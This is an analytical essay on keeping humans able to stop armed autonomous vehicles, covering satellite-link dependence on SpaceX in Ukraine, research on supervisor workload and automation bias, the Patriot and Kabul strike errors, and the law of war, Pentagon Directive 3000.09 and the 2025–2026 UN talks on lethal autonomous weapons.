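The last row includes some uses of LUCAS, which, according to TWZ, can work as a fire-and-forget weapon without a satellite link. If SpaceX objected to such a strike and disconnected the drone in flight, the drone would still hit its target, and nobody could divert it to avoid hitting a bus.

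Locking a drone boat's missiles whenever it loses contact is the cautious rule, but it lets the satellite operator disarm the boat at any time by cutting the link. If the boat instead keeps its permission to fire, the operator can't disarm it, but could leave it attacking without supervision. A navy that distrusts the operator therefore has a reason to choose the more dangerous rule. Better protection against a deliberate cut-off would weaken that reason.

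### Protecting the link

One remedy is for the government to own the network. The US Space Force is developing the Space Data Network Backbone, a group of satellites meant to give weapon systems secure, fast data links (Host, 2026, *A Closer Look at the USSF’s Space Data Network Backbone*). SpaceX is supplying it under a $2.29 billion agreement, but ownership should still give the government more say over the network's use, provided government staff can run it. If the Journal's sources are right about October, calling a service government-controlled does not ensure that the government controls it. American ownership also does not help Ukraine, which would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

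A second supplier gives a commander an alternative if the first restricts service. A Pentagon official told TWZ that the department was working on options with other low-orbit companies, although TWZ describes SpaceX's competitors as more limited in scale. *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has already spread its aircraft-tracking satellite work across several companies, but those satellites are not for carrying orders. A second American supplier might protect Ukraine from a decision by SpaceX but probably not from one by the White House.

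Contracts can forbid sudden disconnection, but a commander can't enforce a contract during a 30-second countdown. In 2024 Mike Gallagher, a US congressman, wrote to Musk that SpaceX was possibly breaching its obligations by withholding service from American personnel in Taiwan. SpaceX disputed this, and Marine Link reports that two years later Reuters could not determine whether the personnel had since received service. The protections in the Pentagon's current contracts are not public. According to YAC News, the Space Force's programme for guaranteeing commercial satellite services in wartime has so far signed up only companies that monitor space, and none that provide communications. Ukraine's position is weaker still. The Pentagon pays for its Starshield service, so Ukraine may have no contract of its own to enforce.

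A useful clause would require the satellite operator to keep carrying stop orders and position reports for any vehicle already on a mission, even after withdrawing all other service. The supervisor would lose the video but could still call the vehicle back.

Relaying messages through a few vehicles weakens the supplier's power over price. At $25,000 each, terminals for ten LUCAS drones would cost $250,000, or $50,000 if only two drones carried them. But the supplier could then cut all ten off from satellite communication by disconnecting those two.

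### Refusal as a check on the use of force

There is a case for letting suppliers refuse. A company that carries the video and orders for a strike is helping to carry it out, and arguably should not have to help with every attack a customer chooses. Musk has called offensive use of Starlink "inappropriate for a commercial company". The company also takes on some of the danger. According to YAC News, Musk linked the October limits to the risk that Russia would destroy Starlink satellites. An outsider may also object to a bad order when everyone in the chain of command has gone along with it. If DroneXL is right about the train, the February block took a weapon away from people who had used it to kill civilians.

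The first argument against letting the operator overrule the commander is that the operator may know too little to judge an attack. It can apply a speed limit knowing only a terminal's speed and rough location, which reveal almost nothing about whether an attack is lawful. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukrainian pilots use Starshield both to strike Russian depots and to ram Russia's jet-powered attack drones. The limit hampered both. Zelensky said in November that Russian drones were hitting electricity substations because interceptor crews could no longer reach many of the drones near the front. A limit meant to restrain Ukraine's strikes on Russian forces would therefore also have weakened its defence of its own power supply.

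Holding anyone accountable for a refusal is also hard when nobody admits to it. Senator Thom Tillis announced an inquiry into the Pentagon's role in October, and in November Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told SpaceX to preserve its records on Ukraine's access. A military commander who stopped air-defence missions without warning would at least have superiors who could demand an explanation.

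Much of this objection no longer applies if the supplier refuses openly and in advance. A company that publishes its terms and declines to connect armed vehicles leaves the commander free to find another link or cancel the mission. Disconnecting an armed vehicle that is already on a mission is much harder to defend, because the supplier usually can't know whether the vehicle will hold fire or carry on with nobody able to stop it.

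## Whether supervisors notice errors and act on them

Even when a stop order would arrive in time, a supervisor has to see a reason to send it. The earlier calculations for the drone boat assumed that a watch officer with a usable picture recognises nine fishing boats in ten, but that figure was invented. The true rate would depend on how many vehicles the officer is watching, how long the officer has been on duty, how often the software is right, and whether the picture is good enough to check the software against.

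### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can change target in flight, so someone has to monitor them and decide where they go. Cummings describes a two-screen display for simulating this job, with a map of every missile and target on one screen. In an experiment published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles at a time. The missiles flew themselves, but the participants had to send them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty.

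With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was going on. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. The experiment also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that performance drops sharply once a person is busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. But the participants only had to redirect missiles to targets that others had already chosen, and did not have to work out whether a target was actually something else, such as a fishing boat.

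A watch officer can be busy for far less than 70 per cent of the time and still miss a deadline. Suppose the navy's ten drone boats send a total of 30 target reports an hour at random moments, and the officer takes 22 seconds to notice and judge each one. This keeps the officer busy for about 18 per cent of the time. But each boat fires 30 seconds after its report and needs one second to lock its missiles, so the officer has 29 seconds to respond. If a report arrives less than 15 seconds after the officer starts on another, the officer can't finish both in time. That happens to about 12 per cent of reports, or three to four an hour.

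Engineers use a simple formula to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle:

number of vehicles ≈ 1 + (time a vehicle can run alone ÷ time it then needs from the operator)

One operator can supervise an estimated ten vehicles if each runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. If each vehicle also waits a minute before the operator notices it, the time it needs doubles and the estimate falls to five or six.

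Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including the time vehicles spend waiting for an operator cut the estimate of how many vehicles one operator can control by up to 67 per cent in one simulation. Most of the waiting arose because operators had lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36 per cent.

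In these simulations, an inattentive operator left vehicles waiting for help, whereas the drone boat would go ahead and fire.

### Several vehicles over a poor link

Southern (2010), in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, tested how delayed messages affect a team of one operator, an automated planner and several uncrewed vehicles. In the simulated system, OPS-USERS, the operator and planner direct the vehicles, which search for targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. The operator identifies targets, confirms weapon launches, changes the plan and answers chat messages. Southern also varied which members of the team could exchange messages.

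Poor communications did little harm to search performance, and worsening them did no further harm. Performance at tracking and destroying targets fell as delays grew, especially when the network had few connections. Southern found no evidence that the operator could compensate by replanning more often. Commanders should therefore not assume that vehicles that search well over a bad link will also attack well over it.

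The operator in these runs was a computer model that Southern built from data on people in an earlier experiment. Under the original conditions, its results were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. With the model, Southern could test far more combinations of delay and network than would have been practical with volunteers. But it imitated an average person working with good communications, so the results can't show whether real people would become more careful or more careless as the link got worse.

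### Four hours with little to do

On a quiet patrol, the watch officer is more likely to have too little to do than too much. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. As the hours passed, they became less able to keep their attention on the task, but they generally reacted faster to events generated by the system. This is worrying because a mistake that the screen doesn't flag is much harder for a supervisor to catch than a prompt.

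Operators who are often distracted can still perform well. In *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, Hart studied a similar mission to search for, track and destroy targets. Operators with low vigilance did worse than those with high vigilance, but the second-best performer was often distracted and coped by returning to the task at regular intervals.

This strategy works only if a vehicle can wait a few minutes for help, and the drone boat can't. An alarm with every target report would call the officer back, but no alarm will sound if the patrol box crosses a ferry route and the software has no rule about ferries. Cook and Smallman point out that vehicles will improve greatly, but their supervisors will have the same limited attention and memory as today's operators.

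### One commander and more than 100 robots

The strongest evidence that one person can supervise a large group comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small aircraft and ground robots in mock towns. In its final field exercise, at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021, a single commander directed more than 100 robots. Researchers led by Julie Adams of Oregon State University estimated the commander's workload from sensors the commander wore. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

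The commander could handle so many robots because, unlike someone redirecting missiles one by one, the commander gave the whole swarm a task, such as surveying a building, and software chose the robots and planned their routes. Coded tags that the robots could read represented enemies and other objects of interest, so the commander never had to decide from a blurred picture whether a vessel was carrying nets or missiles. A mistake also could not have killed any fishermen. The workload measurements came from one person, so they can't show how an average officer would cope.

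OFFSET is good evidence that a person can assign tasks to a swarm and follow its progress, but not that the same person could also check the swarm's targets. If each of 100 robots reported a target every half hour and each report took 22 seconds to judge, one person would need 73 minutes to judge an hour's reports.

### A robot's advice on whether to kill

Even a supervisor with plenty of time may defer to the machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people made decisions about simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each. Symbols marked four as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether the place contained enemies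 or civilians.

After participants gave an initial answer, a robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with it. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot's opinion was random.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
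| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a lifelike humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to a watch officer, who would see only a label on a screen. Participants changed their answers more often if they thought the robot was intelligent, and less often if they had been confident in their first answer.

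Suppose a watch officer would recognise every fishing boat unaided but deferred to the software two-thirds of the time. With the earlier figures for the picture and the link, the officer would prevent about 27 attacks on 100 fishing boats instead of 73.

The experiments probably exaggerate the danger for trained officers. Holbrook and colleagues made the task difficult on purpose, never told participants whether they had been right, and say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. The symbol was gone when participants had to answer, so they had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's answer. Deferring to the robot made some sense unless they had realised that its answers were guesses.

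### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task in which people could check more of the evidence themselves. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could change their answer after seeing it, and did so in 23 per cent of those rounds.

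People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. After allowing for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with a little background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. These figures include people who rightly corrected a mistake, so they measure how often people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

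*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment in May 2025 that gave the task from the earlier survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared the cadets with 702 people from that survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

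Those percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Both are far below the rates at which Holbrook's participants gave way. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that people who can look at the wing for themselves have less need to trust the AI. For the drone boat, this is an argument for never starting a countdown without a usable picture.

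Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is less convincing because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change. The 516 cadet trials they counted are roughly all the easier rounds in which cadets had AI advice.

But rejecting a machine's correct output can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

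### Mistakes that a supervisor makes by doing nothing

These experiments come closer to testing approval than a veto, because they measured how often people changed an answer to follow bad advice. Under a veto, the watch officer follows bad advice by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure how often people fail to act when nothing prompts them. They also cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. If officers feel the same way, some may let an attack go ahead that they would have refused to approve.

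Another difference is that Holbrook's participants and the cadets gave their own answers before receiving any advice, whereas the watch officer reads "missile boat, 94 per cent" first and may never form an independent opinion.

Better software could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If 99 per cent of the drone boat's reports are right and an officer handles five in each watch, the officer will see a mistake about once in 20 watches, after nearly a hundred correct reports.

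In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, several participants said they didn't trust a computer's moral judgement, and none reported blindly following the robot that advised them. But the study was about moral choices, and people may feel more entitled to disagree with a machine about those than about whether a shape on a screen is a missile boat. People may also be unaware of how much advice influences them.

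### Two aircraft shot down by Patriots

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show what can happen when operators have very little time to check an automated weapon. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the equipment for telling friend from foe failed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings.

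The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, so the crew believed they were under attack. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, compared with the 15 seconds operators get to veto a launch in automatic mode. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry also found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms.

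These operators controlled their weapon without a satellite link, so a faster connection would not have helped. They had a radar track and a label but no picture of the aircraft. The drone boat's watch officer would be in a similar position once the boat switched to its slow link and stopped sending pictures.

### Eight hours of video over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, American drone crews followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the people watching the car wrongly believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The crews fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

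People selected the car, interpreted the video and approved the strike, with no autonomous targeting involved. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and failures of communication. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer would have noticed the child only by looking for one.

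Two minutes is four times as long as the drone boat's countdown. More time might have saved the Patriot crew from their mistake, but the people watching the Toyota had hours and used them to collect evidence for the wrong conclusion. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the strike on the Toyota, because humans approved it. On the drone boat, the software's label could have the same effect as the suspicion about the Toyota, because an officer who has read "missile boat" may mistake a pile of nets for a missile launcher.

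### What has helped

Warning operators when they were about to miss something produced one of the clearest measured improvements. In a simulation, software tracked operators' eye movements and predicted when they would fail to keep uncrewed aircraft out of hazard areas. Warnings at those moments halved the damage to the aircraft compared with no warnings.

The software could do this because it had the locations of the hazards. It could not have warned a watch officer about a fishing boat that it had classified as a missile boat, but it could have warned that the countdown was running and the officer had not yet looked at the picture.

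Alerts are a less certain remedy for boredom. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant supervised simulated vehicles for two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but possibly unsuitable for those who could concentrate for long periods. A headquarters might therefore do better to adjust the alerts to each officer.

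Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive advice, or giving advice only when they ask for it. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a very different task from deciding whether to launch a missile. Holbrook and colleagues' own results suggest that answering first is not enough, since participants who had already committed to an answer still deferred to the advice most of the time. The navy could hide the label until the watch officer had studied the picture. This would use up some of the 30 seconds, but the officer would at least begin with the evidence.

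Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations of an AI system's reasoning made misplaced trust more likely when they were too simple or too demanding, especially among people who knew little about AI. The designs that worked best got people to check the output independently. A display that pointed to the features behind the software's label, such as a missile launcher on the deck, would help only if the officer could also see them in the picture.

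Training may also help, though it is hard to say by how much. The cadets' error rate was less than half the public's, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have shown that training was the reason. The cadets also started out better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against the public's 52 per cent, although the comparison allows for this. A short course could even do harm if it took officers only to the peak of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where people know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to doubt it. The Patriot inquiry points to a more specific remedy, training crews on false alarms as well as real threats.

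After Kabul, Said recommended having somebody in the strike team whose job is to challenge the others' assumptions. At the drone boat's headquarters, a second officer could judge the picture without seeing the label or the first officer's answer, and either could stop the attack. If each recognised 90 per cent of fishing boats and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred:

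0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

A second officer would help less than if the two officers' mistakes were unrelated, because both would be looking at the same blurred picture. Adding one would also double the staff needed for each watch, and the pair would mistakenly stop more attacks on real missile boats.

### Tests with real operators and real links

Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe meaningful human control as a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface" in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper published in August by the German research institute fortiss. They want defence agencies to test ways to override, intervene and abort with actual operators under representative mission conditions. The operators must be able to inspect the decision they are supposed to override. Their orders must also travel over the kind of link the force would really have, or the study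 will test an interface that fails when the link is denied.

The institute hopes to take part in this kind of work, so it has an interest in recommending it. But the experiments so far have left the gap it describes. The missile study used navy personnel who did not have to identify targets, Southern tested poor communications without live operators, and the cadets judged aircraft but did not have to keep a long watch or stop a weapon. Sofia and colleagues place the tests in 2029 and 2030, but militaries already use armed uncrewed vehicles.

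A realistic test would also be slow. To measure a recognition rate of about 90 per cent to within five percentage points, researchers would need to show officers roughly 140 mistakes. At one mistake per four-hour watch, that would take 560 hours. Inserting a mistake every ten minutes would shorten the test to about a day, but the officers would soon learn to expect mistakes, which they would have no reason to do on a quiet night in the strait.

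## What law and policy require of human intervention

A navy deciding whether its drone boat may keep attacking while out of contact with its operators has to obey the law of war and its own government's policy, and may one day have to obey new international rules. Most of these texts describe human control in general terms, so the navy's lawyers would have to work out from each one whether a person must be able to intervene after launch.

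### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war places three main duties on attackers. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids excessive harm to civilians, but no formula settles what is excessive. Sinking a missile boat that is about to fire on a troopship might justify some risk to a nearby fishing crew, but might not if the boat is limping home with a broken engine. Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians.

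Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most countries have joined, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target and take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. Somebody must then cancel or suspend the attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

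The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but many lawyers regard the duty to cancel or suspend as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Red Cross's study of customary law describes a slightly softer duty, to do everything feasible to stop the attack. The protocol is less demanding about fights between ships, for which it requires "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of naval law that experts published in the 1990s, includes the duty to cancel or suspend attacks at sea.

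None of this makes autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves, according to *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research staff. The paper says that commanders can weigh some questions before an attack, but that autonomous weapons raise legal and ethical problems when decisions have to be made during it. The duty to suspend concerns decisions of this second kind.

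### Whether the duty to suspend needs a working link

Article 57 does not mention communications, and lawyers can read it in two ways.

On the narrower reading, the duty applies only to a person who learns of the problem and can do something about it. Britain declared when it joined the protocol in 1998 that the duty covers only those with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. If the drone boat is out of contact and attacks a fishing boat, nobody at headquarters can stop it. The navy would then have broken the law only if it was wrong to send the boat out knowing this could happen. This reading fits ordinary missiles, which are not unlawful merely because nobody can call them back.

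Several governments defended a similar position in September 2026, at the last session of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial speech-recognition transcript, records Singapore's objection to a proposal, apparently Ireland's, that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon operates. Singapore's delegate said this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be unworkable in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Israel's delegate said people could exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

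The broader reading starts from the duty to choose weapons and methods carefully. On this reading, if a link is feasible and would let people catch mistakes, a force that attacks without one has neglected a precaution, even if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, a force could escape the duty to suspend by buying weapons that never report what they detect.

The two readings differ on who has to notice the problem. Suppose that 30 hours into the patrol, with the link down, the drone boat's camera records a clear picture of fishing nets on the deck of a supposed missile boat. The software ignores them and fires. On the narrower reading, nothing had become apparent to anyone, because the law binds people, not machines. On the broader reading, the commander is responsible for letting the boat attack when no human could see its pictures.

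Although the Red Cross thinks the duty continues after launch, it does not demand a link for every weapon. Its delegate told the same session that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A six-hour mission in an empty stretch of ocean might meet that test without a link.

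The narrower reading is closer to the wording on suspending an attack, but the duty to choose methods carefully still gives a force reasons to keep a link. Those reasons are stronger the longer the weapon operates and the more its surroundings can change. Very little is likely to become apparent during a missile's 20-second flight, but a good deal will over 48 hours in a strait full of ferries and fishing boats. A navy that could stay in contact with its boat but let it attack out of contact would struggle to show that it had taken every feasible precaution. A navy has a better excuse for losing contact if the enemy jammed its link, but the jamming doesn't by itself justify letting the boat continue to attack.

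Singapore's air-defence example is a good objection to requiring intervention everywhere. It is a weaker objection to a rule that requires intervention only when it is feasible, because a supervisor with three seconds can't feasibly do much.

### Judgment in the Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 binds the American armed forces, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without new legislation. The 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the right level varies with the circumstances, and that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon but broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. The drone boat's commander makes all those decisions before the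 boat leaves port, so the general standard does not require anyone to be able to stop the boat later.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive classifies weapons mainly by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less by how sophisticated the technology is. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person. A navy therefore could not make its boat "operator-supervised" by having a second program watch the first.

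That label matters because of a review by three senior officials. Most autonomous weapons need their approval before development starts and again before the military fields them. Two groups of operator-supervised weapons escape the review, provided they attack objects and not people:

- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle one by one;
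- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations.

Under American policy, some weapons are easier to approve if a human can intervene, but others can be approved without that ability. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The drone boat in the strait is hunting missile boats, so it would need the review even if the human veto worked perfectly. The need for review would be less clear if the navy described the same patrol as self-defence. A missile boat ten kilometres away is both a target worth hunting and a threat to the drone boat, so the exemption would be easy to apply too broadly.

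The directive also requires realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts, and clear procedures for trained operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off. It doesn't require those procedures to work from 1,500 kilometres away. The Congressional Research Service (2024) says systems must be robust enough to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failure. A weapon must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for example because it has learned from new data. A navy that retrained its boat's software to recognise fishing nets would therefore have to check that the software still recognised missile boats.

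The US government has argued that more autonomy can itself be a precaution. In another 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it said that automated targeting could let weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If so, human intervention may make things worse, as it did when the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification. But although accuracy is a reason to trust a weapon to hit what it aims at, it does not justify leaving operators unable to contact the weapon when a ceasefire begins.

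In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed January 2023 as the date of the directive's most recent update. A law passed in late 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any changes to the directive. That July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a more modest update. Tan writes that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement matters because the definitions determine which weapons the three officials review.

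### The UN draft of December 2025

The UN's expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, the group's task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the talks.

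His draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that autonomous weapons would comply with international law. It banned the use of such weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also listed measures that governments "should" take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
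- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- make sure the weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The words "and/or" meant that no person had to be able to stop the weapon. A veto that worked in time would satisfy the fourth measure, but so would the drone boat locking its own missiles after 48 hours, even if its link had failed in the first hour.

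Most of the list fits the view that control lies in the orders a commander gives before launch. The patrol box sets a perimeter, the 48 hours set a duration, and the four missiles limit the number of engagements. Only the third measure clearly called for a human after launch, and it applied only if the weapon was about to change its own mission. The ambulance vehicle described earlier, which took a longer detour than its commander had allowed when its message didn't get through, would have been a borderline case, because it is unclear whether going 2 percentage points over a 5 per cent limit is "significant".

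### The last week of talks

By the final session, the wording had changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate explained that some could read the old phrase, presented as a single concept, as "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Israel had objected to it for that reason and welcomed the new order. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force needs. By that reasoning, the edge of the drone boat's patrol box is a form of control, even though no person enforces it when the boat reaches it. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old wording but were willing to accept the new one.

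The delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were requirements or suggestions. Canada said that control could be direct or indirect, that people could exercise it before or during an attack, and that governments did not have to apply every measure. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. The Red Cross wanted all of the measures to apply to every autonomous weapon and pointed out that they required little. They set no maximum area or time, and some required only that a user *can* do something, so a supervisor would need the ability to act but would not have to use it.

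The limits on scale had also loosened since December. The Red Cross asked the group to restore the reference to the number of engagements, along with an even older restriction that limited targets to those that are military by nature. That restriction would rule out attacks on a fishing boat that the enemy has borrowed to carry ammunition. A weapon that identifies targets by appearance could easily confuse such a boat with an ordinary one.

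On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph that told governments not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

The group made more cuts before adopting its report the next night. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the governments that insisted on weakening the text. The final version dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it covers only the law of war instead of all international law. The group also removed the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable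 and traceable. Campaigners had complained in January that this requirement was missing, and it had been restored during 2026. Britain had been willing to keep most of it in a qualified form, with weapons "sufficiently" predictable, but thought "traceable" added little.

The loss of "explainable" affects intervention because a watch officer who can't tell why the software has classified a vessel as a missile boat has less information for deciding whether to stop the software.

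Austria told a meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. It still called the common understanding "no minor feat".

### What the final report counts as autonomous

The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded before the adoption that the group understood this to depend on what the system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class is still autonomous, as it is under the Pentagon's directive.

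The drone boat is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon under this description, even though the watch officer can veto an attack, because the boat can complete one without the officer doing anything. A boat that normally waits for approval would probably also count if it had a mode in which it didn't wait.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, calls the description a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. This excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery if the battery can operate without that data. The new text refers to components "operating together", which Sari thinks is looser. In a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that make up the weapon could change from one attack to the next, and equipment that is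 not a weapon might need a legal review because it *may* contribute to an attack. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old. If Sari is right, a navy might have to consider whether the satellite terminal that passes radar data between its boats is part of the weapon.

The chair's summary for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* lists a requirement for control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise it. Human Rights Watch counts this among the report's strengths. But the governments that agreed to it differ on what it requires after launch. Hours before the adoption, Turkey put on record its view that constant direct control is unnecessary.

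### British and Russian policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence wants human involvement that suits the context. In its 2022 policy on military AI, it said this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. A weapon that nobody can reach after launch could therefore be acceptable under this policy.

Its delegate reasoned at the final UN session that Article 57 requires people to judge expected effects and military advantage, and that armed forces carry out those judgments through "measures of control" on the weapon and on how and where they use it. The delegate warned that focusing on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life could miss other important controls. This position is close to the Australian "system of control" described earlier. But the duty to suspend an attack exists because the facts may turn out differently from what people judged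 beforehand.

In the week after the report's adoption, Russia's delegate said that human control over how autonomous weapons function is an important means of complying with the law of war, but that governments should decide for themselves what form it takes. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans and thought the weapons could reduce the harm war does.

Neither Britain nor Russia requires that a person be able to stop an attack in real time, so they are closer on this point than their general attitudes suggest. They differ in how much they will let others examine. Britain supported legal reviews of new and modified weapons and encouraged governments to share their methods voluntarily. Under Russia's formula, a government could call almost any arrangement human control, and other countries would have no agreed standard for disputing it.

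### Two more years of talks

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. By September, 76 countries supported negotiating a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 members, or about 55 per cent. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block negotiations that a majority supports. Two weeks before the conference ended, the German parliament's researchers wrote that a binding agreement looked rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition.

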